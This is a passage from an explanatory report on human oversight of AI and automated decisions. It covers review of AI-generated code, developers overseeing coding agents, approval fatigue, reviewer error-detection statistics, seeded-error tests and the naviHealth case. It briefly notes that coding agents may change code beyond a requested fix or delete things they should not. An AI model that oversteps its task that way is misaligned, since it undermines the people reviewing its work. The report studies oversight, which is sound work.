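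Perhaps the lost human reviews had caught few serious errors, the automated reviewers caught them instead, or the errors have yet to surface. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and He and colleagues caution that revert rates do not measure defects, outages or how hard code is to maintain. They consider their results evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, so results may differ elsewhere.

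Evidence from other projects is mixed too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. It also cites research that found many AI-generated pull requests receive no review.

A developer may also be the only person overseeing an *agent*, an AI system that plans a task and carries it out with little supervision. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee agents, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Afterwards, many skimmed the output, checked the agent's plan instead of its code, or took passing tests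 as proof that the code was correct. Some felt they had to reread everything after each fix, because the agent might have changed other parts as well.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these habits necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Some developers were exceptions, including one who said he reads and approves every line because colleagues rely on him to know how the code works. Others reduced their reviewing work by splitting tasks into small pieces they could test separately. The interviews took place in mid-2025 and mostly concerned small tasks, which are easier to review than the longer jobs agents have since taken on.

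Agents can also ask permission before they take an action, such as deleting a file. Each request interrupts someone who wants the task finished. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency, as requests pile up, to approve them without reading them. Neither interviews like these nor approval rates alone can establish how common it is. It would be more useful to know how often people approve requests they should refuse, and how long they take to answer.

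### Four ways to ration attention

An organisation that can't review everything has to choose what not to review. The agency in the earlier example makes 12,000 decisions a day, and its reviewers can carefully review 300. To keep the comparison simple, the table assumes that 600 of the decisions are wrong and that reviewers recognise every error they see. The shares of errors in the table are invented.

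| Remedy | What the reviewers examine | Errors corrected per day | What they leave unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 300 decisions drawn at random | About 15 | 11,700 decisions, with about 585 errors |
| Risk-based triage | The 300 decisions rated most likely to be wrong, of which 40 percent are | 120 | 11,700 lower-rated decisions, with 480 errors |
| Cap on volume | All 300 decisions that the agency lets the system make | About 15, which is all of them | No automated decisions, but 11,700 cases wait or need another procedure |
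| Automated pre-screening | 300 of the 1,560 decisions that a second system flags | About 81 | 10,440 unflagged decisions, with 180 errors, and 1,260 flagged ones |

Random sampling corrects few wrong decisions, but it lets the agency estimate how often the whole system is wrong. If 15 of the 300 sampled decisions are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5 percent, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. After 20 working days of sampling, the margin shrinks to about 0.6 points. A sample can still miss problems that affect few people. If 60 of the daily decisions concern people with foreign job titles, only one or two will turn up in a day's sample, so the agency would have to draw extra cases from groups it is worried about.

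Triage corrects far more errors in this example, but only because the risk rating is good. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues practise a version of it, checking changes to established systems closely and prototypes lightly. With decisions about people, the rating may repeat the original mistake. If it relied on the software's confidence, the warehouse applicant would be among the last reviewed, like the low scorers in the ICO's recruitment example. Spending 50 of the 300 daily reviews on randomly chosen low-risk cases would mean about 18 fewer corrections a day, but it would show whether those cases are in fact low-risk.

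A cap on volume is the only one of these remedies that leaves time for a person to consider every automated decision. But it makes people wait, and for someone who needs a benefit payment this week, a delay can do as much harm as a mistake. The cap also doesn't ensure that reviewers use the extra time. A narrower option is to forbid certain actions. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed keeps a list of things an agent may never delete, so he doesn't have to judge those deletions one by one.

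Pre-screening can cover every case, but reviewers must also check its false alarms. The second system in the table catches 70 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 10 percent of the correct decisions. It cuts the incoming work from 1,200 hours a day to 156, still more than five times what the reviewers can handle. It also misses any error that both systems make. If neither recognises the foreign job title, the first wrongly rejects the applicant and the second doesn't flag the rejection. The company that He and colleagues studied relied on this remedy, adding automated approval late in the period. Its stable revert rates are encouraging, but researchers have only begun to evaluate automated code reviewers.

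He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to monitor what people no longer read. Under the ICO's test, an agency that applied this advice to decisions about people would have to treat any decisions no one read as solely automated.

### What to measure

An average review time can hide large differences between reviews. In the agency's case, an average of 9 seconds could mean that reviewers spend 9 seconds on every decision, or that they spend six minutes on each of 290 decisions and about a third of a second on each of the rest. There may be no real reviews in the first case, but there are 290 in the second. An organisation should therefore look at the whole distribution of review times. It can time a set of careful reviews and count how many recorded reviews were shorter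 than the fastest of them.

The review system should also log whether the reviewer opened the file, and which documents in it. Someone who never opened the file can't have noticed a fact that appears only there. A record that the file was opened is weaker evidence of review, because a reviewer can leave it on screen without reading it and that time would still be logged as review.

Finally, it should compare review times by outcome. If rejected applicants get four seconds and invited ones get five minutes, the average for all applicants doesn't show how short the rejection reviews were. Comparing times for overrides and agreements can also show that the software makes overriding more work. If agreeing takes one click but overriding requires a written justification, a reviewer with a full queue has a reason to agree. The organisation can reduce that pressure by making both take about the same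 effort.

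## Whether reviewers catch errors

A recruiter can spend six minutes carefully reviewing a file and still agree with a wrongful rejection. Review times show only whether he had a chance to notice the mistake. To find out whether he notices mistakes, his employer needs cases where somebody already knows the right answer.

Psychologists analyse tasks like the recruiter's with *signal detection theory*. In this model, every file arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong rejections arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the levels overlap, because some correct rejections look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The recruiter overrides the software when his suspicion passes a certain level, his *threshold*. If he lowers it, he rescues more good candidates but also lets through more unsuitable ones.

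His *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is his ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, wherever he sets the threshold. His employer can calculate it from his hit rate H and his false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 2 percent becomes about −2. A reviewer who overrides at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is 0.

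Whether a reviewer's sensitivity is good enough depends on how often the software is wrong. If a share p of its outputs are wrong, then

share of errors after review = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F

Here p(1 − H) is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer lets through, and (1 − p)F is the share of correct outputs that he spoils. Without review the share of errors would be p, so review reduces errors only if

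H/F > (1 − p)/p

The formula applies to yes-or-no decisions, in which overriding a wrong output always produces the right one. It also weights all errors equally.

### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. Reviewer A has a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. She corrects 30 of the errors and reverses 19 of the 950 correct decisions, which leaves 39 errors. Reviewer B overrides 5 percent of the cases at random. On average he corrects 2.5 errors and reverses 47.5 correct decisions, which leaves 95 errors.

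Reviewer A makes 49 overrides and reviewer B makes 50, so a manager who sees only the override rate can't tell that A removes about a fifth of the errors and B nearly doubles them.

Now suppose the provider improves the software until only 10 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, and A works as before. She corrects 6 errors but wrongly changes about 20 correct decisions, so her review raises the number of errors from 10 to about 24. Her hit rate is still 30 times her false-alarm rate. For her review to reduce errors, that ratio had to exceed 19 when 5 percent of the outputs were wrong, but it has to exceed 99 when 1 percent are.

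She could respond by raising her threshold until her false-alarm rate fell to 0.1 percent, but with the same sensitivity (a d′ of about 2.3), she would then catch only about 22 percent of the errors.

| Reviewer | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Total overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, software 5 percent wrong | 50 | 30 | 19 | 49 | 39 |
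| B, software 5 percent wrong | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 50 | 95 |
| A, software 1 percent wrong | 10 | 6 | 19.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| A with a higher threshold, software 1 percent wrong | 10 | 2.2 | 1 | 3.2 | 8.8 |

Reviewer A could not get noticeably below 8.8 errors with any threshold. When the software is this accurate, a reviewer as good as A can remove about one error in eight, and only by not acting on most of her suspicions.

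If missing an error does k times as much harm as overturning a correct decision, the required ratio falls to (1 − p)/(pk). At her original threshold, A is worth having in the 1 percent system if a missed error is more than 3.3 times as harmful. If the employer never chooses a value for k, each reviewer is left to set a threshold by temperament.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act reflects a choice of this kind for systems that identify people biometrically. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose reviewers like A check 1,000 matches, 50 of them wrong. One reviewer would accept 20 wrong matches and reject 19 correct ones. If two reviewers judge independently and either can reject a match, they would accept only 8 wrong matches but reject about 38 correct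 ones, so total errors would rise from 39 to about 46. The rule makes sense if acting on a wrong match is much worse than rejecting a correct one, and it works less well if both reviewers look at the same screen and make the same mistake.

### Why people miss errors

A reviewer may be less accurate than the machine. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a short review of the research for general readers, gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is right 90 percent of the time and doctors who are right 80 percent of the time. Suppose the diagnosis is a yes-or-no question, and a doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. If she overrides the tool whenever she disagrees with it, she overrides 80 percent of its wrong answers (her hit rate) and 20 percent of its right ones (her false-alarm rate). The ratio is 4, but it would have to be above 9 to reduce errors, because the tool is right nine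 times as often as it is wrong. Errors instead double from 10 to 20 percent, because the final diagnosis is always hers. To reduce errors, she has to know which of her disagreements to act on, for instance because she has learned something from examining the patient that the tool had no data on.

Automation bias can stop reviewers from using what they know. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish two kinds of mistake it causes. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when pilots rely on cockpit automation instead of looking for information themselves. In a *commission error*, a person acts on a mistaken recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a recruiter confirms the rejection of the warehouse applicant with her CV open in front of him. The paper reviews studies that link automation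 bias to complex tasks and time pressure, and one that found less of it among people who had to account for their decisions to others.

The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists, while most research on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts of what people will do. Hiring involves both kinds of judgment. A recruiter can check whether an applicant ran a depot, but can only forecast whether she will be a good supervisor.

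Automation bias can raise a reviewer's threshold for overriding the software or reduce his sensitivity to its errors. If he notices problems but defers to the software, his employer can encourage him to override it more often. That encouragement will mostly produce false alarms if he has stopped looking for evidence.

Attention also fades over time. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Attention may fade more slowly when reviewing files, which is less monotonous because each file calls for a decision.

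Errors are harder to catch when they are rare, even for someone paying attention. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. As software improves and makes fewer errors, its reviewers may become less likely to catch those that remain.

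Catching a smaller share of errors when they become rare may be partly a sensible adjustment. It is the best strategy for a reviewer if missing an error is as bad as raising a false alarm. But a luggage screener who does this will let weapons through, which is far worse than opening a harmless bag. The experiment used pictures, so its figures don't transfer directly to people reading case files.

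### Experiments on hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on human-resources and banking professionals. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers then showed each of 1,411 professionals 12 pairs of applicants and asked them to choose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums or repaid more money.

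About a third of the professionals decided without AI. The others saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "generic" system used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" system ignored both characteristics. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them which characteristics it favoured.

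The professionals were equally likely to follow either system. Those who decided alone favoured women. Users of the fair system showed no such preference, while users of the generic system favoured men. The generic system also shifted choices against Italians. All its users had been warned, so a warning was not enough to protect people from biased advice. The experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

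But the professionals did not follow the advice closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. They earned no more than the professionals who had no AI, and most would have earned significantly more by always following either system. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Still, people showed both of the tendencies that oversight is supposed to avoid, since they took on some of the system's discrimination while rejecting much of its useful advice.

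The European Commission (2025) concluded in its summary that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for professionals choosing between strangers based on six characteristics. Follow-up interviews with 13 participants suggested how real review might differ. The professionals thought they could judge an individual's circumstances better than a system could, but they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

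People followed an AI much more closely in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 online participants screen CVs in up to four rounds. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men for interview. Four of the men were similarly qualified. Two of these were white and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, which the researchers signalled through names and club memberships. The fifth man was clearly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

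Wilson and colleagues found that participants choosing job candidates showed no significant racial preference when they received no recommendations, or evenly balanced ones, from a simulated AI. For a high-status job, they chose a white majority about 90 percent of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates, and 9 percent of the time when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI's bias was milder, the participants' preferences did not differ significantly from the AI's. In some conditions, choices shifted even among participants who rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant.

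The experiment doesn't measure how often reviewers catch errors. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so any three were a defensible choice, and participants could let the AI break a tie without choosing a weaker candidate. The harm lay in the pattern across many choices, which nobody could see from a single round. Participants were also not professional recruiters, and the candidates were fictitious. A recruiter might be better at spotting a strong candidate on the reject list. But checking choices one at a time is a poor way to find out whether the software slightly favours one group whenever candidates are close. The aggregate review that Gaube and colleagues recommend is better suited to detecting such a pattern.

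The difference in compliance between the two experiments may also come from the tie. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, which gave them reasons to disagree with the system. This is a guess, because no experiment has compared the two designs directly.

As a possible remedy, Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of unconscious racial associations before screening CVs rather than afterwards. These participants' choices were up to 13 percent less in line with stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

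### What hundreds of experiments show together

The results of single experiments depend heavily on the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Compared with the better of the two, combinations did better when the humans outperformed the AI and worse when the AI outperformed the humans.

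In an update limited to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used 1,955 results from 420 papers. Humans working with AI beat humans alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell short of whichever did better alone, the human or the AI, by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. Still, the earlier analysis found the same pattern in an almost entirely separate set of experiments.

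Whether combining people and software helps depends on what the combination replaces. A hospital that gives its doctors an AI tool can expect them to do better on average than they did before. But if an agency adds a reviewer to software that is already more accurate than its staff, it is doing what tended to produce worse results than the software alone. These results are averages over very different tasks, from making decisions to creating content, and few of those tasks resemble a recruiter reviewing a list of rejected applicants.

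In the update, combinations that split a task between people and AI did better than other combinations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the idea that splitting the task helps as a hypothesis, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too. If it holds for hiring, a recruiter would help more by checking facts, such as what an unfamiliar job title means, than by scoring every candidate again.

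### Reviewers who resisted wrong outputs

The best-known exception to Green's pessimism about reviewers is the child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, which involves trained staff making real decisions.

In August 2016 the county's child-abuse hotline began showing staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for the children named in each call. The staff decided which calls the county should investigate. Because of a software fault, some scores were based on wrong information, often a zero where the database held a record. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been and studied 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

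The tool marked the highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. They investigated 66 percent of all marked calls, but only 57 percent of those marked because of a wrong score. The difference was larger where the fault had made the score too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The county offered services in more than half of the investigated cases that were underscored, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated cases in that range, which suggests that staff had recognised a real risk.

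Staff overrode 43 percent of the wrong marks, but they also overrode 34 percent of all marks, so the first figure is less impressive than it looks. If the corrected score were always right, staff would have been poor at telling which marks to ignore. But the score was only an estimate of risk, and staff had heard the calls, so some of their other overrides may also have been right. They were also worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, except at the top of the scale.

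De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did well because they could still hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, which were often correct when the score was not. The staff also had time to do this, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Nobody assigned these conditions at random, so the study can't show which of them mattered. A particular concern is that staff hired later won't have experience of working without the tool.

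Other research casts doubt on automation bias as a general rule. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that should have made them doubt it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the experiments, the last of which involved 1,345 civil servants.

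In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. It would make review least effective where a system's error matches the reviewer's own prejudice. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal over an algorithm that Dutch authorities had used in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

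### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

These studies don't show how well a particular employer's own recruiter performs. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to find out. An auditor can use a checklist, which might include whether the overseer knows that people tend to overtrust AI. Or the organisation can test whether overseers detect wrong outputs and override them. A checklist takes less work, but the professionals who were warned about the generic system in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would have passed the item on overtrust. Tests need time and expertise, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues propose combining the two, for instance by testing where a checklist leaves the answer unclear.

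*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment by its authors in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. If that is typical, organisations can't rely on experience alone to improve their reviewers.

Airports already test baggage screeners with fake weapons, using a method called *threat image projection*. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the weapon was fake. The airport learns how many of these images its screeners catch, and the screeners get immediate feedback, which people who review files rarely get.

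An employer could run a similar test with invented applicants or anonymised copies of old applications. Two experienced recruiters would first judge each application independently and would have to reach the same outcome. The employer would then attach a wrong output that its software might plausibly produce, such as a low score based on a misread job title. It should vary the kinds of error and how hard they are to spot, because twenty copies of the same mistake would show only whether the reviewer can recognise that mistake.

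The more errors are seeded, the more precisely the test measures a reviewer's true hit rate. The table shows the range of true hit rates compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a reviewer catching 60 percent of the seeded errors.

| Seeded errors | Caught | Plausible true hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31 to 83 percent |
| 30 | 18 | 42 to 75 percent |
| 50 | 30 | 46 to 72 percent |
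| 100 | 60 | 50 to 69 percent |
| 400 | 240 | 55 to 65 percent |

Planting ten errors among the decisions under review can show that review is failing badly, but it can't distinguish a fair reviewer from a good one. For most employers, 50 to 100 planted errors across the whole team would be a reasonable start, though too few to judge individual recruiters.

A high hit rate proves little by itself, because a recruiter who overrides everything catches every error. The employer must also measure false alarms, which is harder. Suppose reviewer A catches 30 of 50 seeded errors and wrongly overrides 6 of 300 correct outputs. Her hit rate is 30 times her false-alarm rate, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 68. If 5 percent of the software's outputs are wrong, the ratio must be above 19 for her to correct more errors than she introduces, so the employer can't tell from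 this test whether her review helps.

With about 1,500 ordinary cases instead of 300, the range would narrow to roughly 20 to 46, which is just enough. An independent recruiter would only need to re-examine the 75 or so cases that A overrode and count how many of the original outputs were correct. The employer would still need a separate random sample of the software's decisions to estimate how often the software is wrong.

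Reviewers must not be able to recognise the seeded files. The files should arrive through the normal queue over several weeks, with the usual attachments and untidiness, and the employer should not reuse them once reviewers have had a chance to discuss them. The employer can tell staff that it runs tests without saying when. This is fairer than secrecy and may make reviewers more careful, so the employer shouldn't assume the measured hit rate will hold if testing stops.

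Seeding also makes errors more common. If 1 percent of 3,000 real outputs are wrong, adding 30 seeded errors doubles the number reviewers encounter. Reviewers may then catch more of the real errors because of the low-prevalence effect, which is a reason to keep seeding permanently. They may also override more correct outputs, so the employer has to keep checking for false alarms.

Testing reviewers with planted errors should not harm real applicants. The employer should never change a real applicant's correct result to a wrong one to see whether reviewers notice. Someone other than the reviewers should keep a list of the planted cases and remove them before any email goes out or any statistics reach management. If a recruiter ranks candidates and gives an interview place to an invented one, the employer must give that place back to the real applicant who would have had it. If the test shows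 that reviewers miss half of the misread job titles, the employer should check past rejections for the same mistake.

Seeded errors can test reviewers only where people agree on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, use fairness in hiring as an example of where they may not. A provider may have built its software around one idea of fairness, and it is unclear whether the deployer's overseer must accept that idea or may apply another. Without an agreed correct outcome, it is hard to prove that automation bias misled a reviewer, and Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the only workable evidence for now. That seems too pessimistic for plain factual errors. An employer can test whether its recruiter notices that the software recorded two years of depot management as a gap, though it can't seed an error about which of two equally qualified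 people deserved the last interview.

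## Whether the responsible person can change the outcome

Suppose the recruiter does notice that the software has misread the warehouse applicant's job title. The policy names him as responsible for the reject list. Whether the applicant gets an interview now depends on what he can do about the error.

He may have no permission to move her off the list. The list may reach him after the rejection emails have gone out, so he can only apologise. He may be able to invite her but not to stop the software from misreading the next foreign job title, because only the provider can change its vocabulary. Or he may have the permissions he needs but still leave her on the list, because his manager counts how often he overrules the software. In each case the employer can name a responsible human, but that person either lacks what Sterz and colleagues call causal power or is discouraged from using it.

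### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At about 4 am, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, and a valve opened to release pressure but then jammed open, letting cooling water drain out. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left other valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the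 control room showed that they were closed.

No instrument directly showed the operators how much cooling water was left, so they had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they switched off the backup pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But they were acting on wrong information in a control room they had not designed, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor despite weeks of trouble with the pipe.

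Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish points out that these accidents became public only after months of inquiries, and that the technicians could not see the malfunction. She chose a few famous accidents and looked mainly at how the American public perceived them, so her article explains how misplaced blame can arise but not how often it does.

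### One case or the whole system

An organisation can give someone control over a single case without giving them control over the system's design. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, could switch pumps on and off but couldn't add a water gauge.

Elish discusses a March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver could have braked, and footage showed her looking down just before the crash. However, the car's built-in emergency braking, which would probably have stopped it in time, was off whenever Uber's own software was driving, and she could not change that from the driver's seat. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

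The recruiter's limits are similar. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 60 applicants a month because of foreign job titles, and he reverses 60 percent of those rejections. That still leaves 24 a month, while changing the software's vocabulary would prevent all 60. If the vocabulary is a setting, someone at the employer can change it. Otherwise the employer depends on the provider, and their contract should say how soon the provider must fix a reported fault and whether the employer can stop using the software in the meantime.

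The person who can change the vocabulary may never see a rejected CV. The recruiter therefore needs a way to report the pattern to someone who can fix it, and that person must be required to reply.

### The price of disagreeing

Even a reviewer with full permission to override decisions may find that doing so takes a lot of time. Suppose a recruiter can approve an automated rejection with one click, but needs 12 minutes to override it because he has to write a reason and call a supervisor. If he thinks ten of today's files deserve an override, he has to find two extra hours.

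A simple model shows how this affects his decisions. Let *c* be what an override costs him, *b* the value he places on correcting a wrong decision, and *q* the probability, in his judgement, that the output is wrong. Overriding is worth his while only if

q > c/b

If he would give an hour of his time to correct a wrongful rejection, a 12-minute override is worth it once he is more than 20 percent sure. Now suppose his manager also counts overrides against him, and he would give up another 42 minutes to avoid that. He then has to be more than 90 percent sure. If the total cost exceeds an hour, he will approve rejections that he knows are wrong. (The model leaves out the harm of overturning a correct decision, which would make him more cautious still.)

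The deterrent raises his threshold for overriding the software without making him any better at spotting mistakes. Suppose a similar deterrent pushed reviewer A from the previous section to her higher threshold while 5 percent of the software's outputs were wrong. She would leave about 40 errors among 1,000 decisions instead of 39. But if all 1,000 of the software's outputs were rejections, about 39 people would be wrongly rejected, compared with 20 before, and a manager who counted only total errors would not notice the increase.

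Asking for an explanation of an override lets someone check it later and may discourage favouritism. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that high-stakes systems have operators justify their decisions in their own words. To avoid discouraging overrides, the employer could require explanations for approvals too, or for a random sample of them if time is short.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that rights to override must be "operationally meaningful, not only formally available". Spatola, a social psychologist, says his research suggests that people in highly automated work gradually get worse at detecting errors, especially when questioning the system seems more trouble than it is worth. If so, making overrides burdensome could eventually make reviewers worse at detecting errors, as well as making them need stronger evidence before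 they override.

### naviHealth's length-of-stay target

The best-documented dispute about such pressure concerns naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The company manages nursing-home rehabilitation for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Its nH Predict software compares a patient with six million others in a database and estimates how long the patient will need care and when they can leave.

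In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth had set its staff a target for keeping to these predictions. Case managers first had to keep stays within 3 percent of the predicted days, and later within 1 percent, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). Employees could be fired if they did not comply, according to an awards entry for the series, the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*. In KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* (2024), STAT's reporter said that some UnitedHealth employees spoke of a "moral crisis".

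STAT reporters Ross and Herman describe a patient named Walter, whose insurer had hired naviHealth to manage her nursing-home care. The software predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Two days before her payment denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure when asserting that she had recovered enough that she no longer qualified for coverage. The insurer declined to discuss her case, citing privacy law.

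One percent of 16.6 days is about four hours. The awards entry describes the target as overall, so some patients could presumably stay longer if others left sooner. But if the company applied the target to a case manager with 20 patients like Walter, she would have only 3.3 extra days to divide among them. If one patient needed ten extra days, the other 19 would have to make up almost a week in total by leaving early.

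UnitedHealth denies that the software decides who gets care. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said that the tool is "used as a guide" to inform providers and families about the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions rest on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

Even if this is true and a doctor makes every coverage decision, the reported target could still have mattered, because staff who risk their jobs by departing from a prediction have a strong reason to agree with it. The target would also make the software's accuracy harder to judge. Normally, a small gap between the predicted and actual length of stay is evidence that the prediction was accurate. When staff have to keep that gap small, it may show only that they ended stays around the time the software predicted.

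A US Senate investigation published in October 2024 found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. In a letter to the company, Blumenthal (2025), the senior Democrat on the investigating subcommittee, noted that insurers said they did not give such technologies final authority over denials. In July 2026 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that newer federal data, from June 2024, indicated that the disparities it had found "either endure or have grown worse". The rise in denials doesn't prove that the target caused it or that the denials were wrong, though insurers reverse most denials that patients appeal.

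Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. In February 2025 a judge ruled that federal law blocked several claims but that the families could still argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

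*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026) may show what happened to staff who disagreed with nH Predict. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines care coordinators and medical directors. The order also covers documents on what the company wanted nH Predict to achieve and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, but not the source code. The court told UnitedHealth to identify the members of its internal AI Review Board, rejecting its argument that the board's work was irrelevant to a contract dispute. The order did not settle whether the company uses nH Predict to decide coverage.

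The families want to represent other policyholders in a class action. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 14 September to submit supporting expert statements. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The families replied in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the request came more than a year too late. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes the recent filings as mostly routine scheduling orders and a new answer from the company. The court has not yet ruled on how naviHealth's staff made their decisions.

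### Feeling responsible

People can feel responsible for an outcome they had no power to change. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. The screen listed six possible actions. In some groups, a simulated AI system greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. In the last round every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

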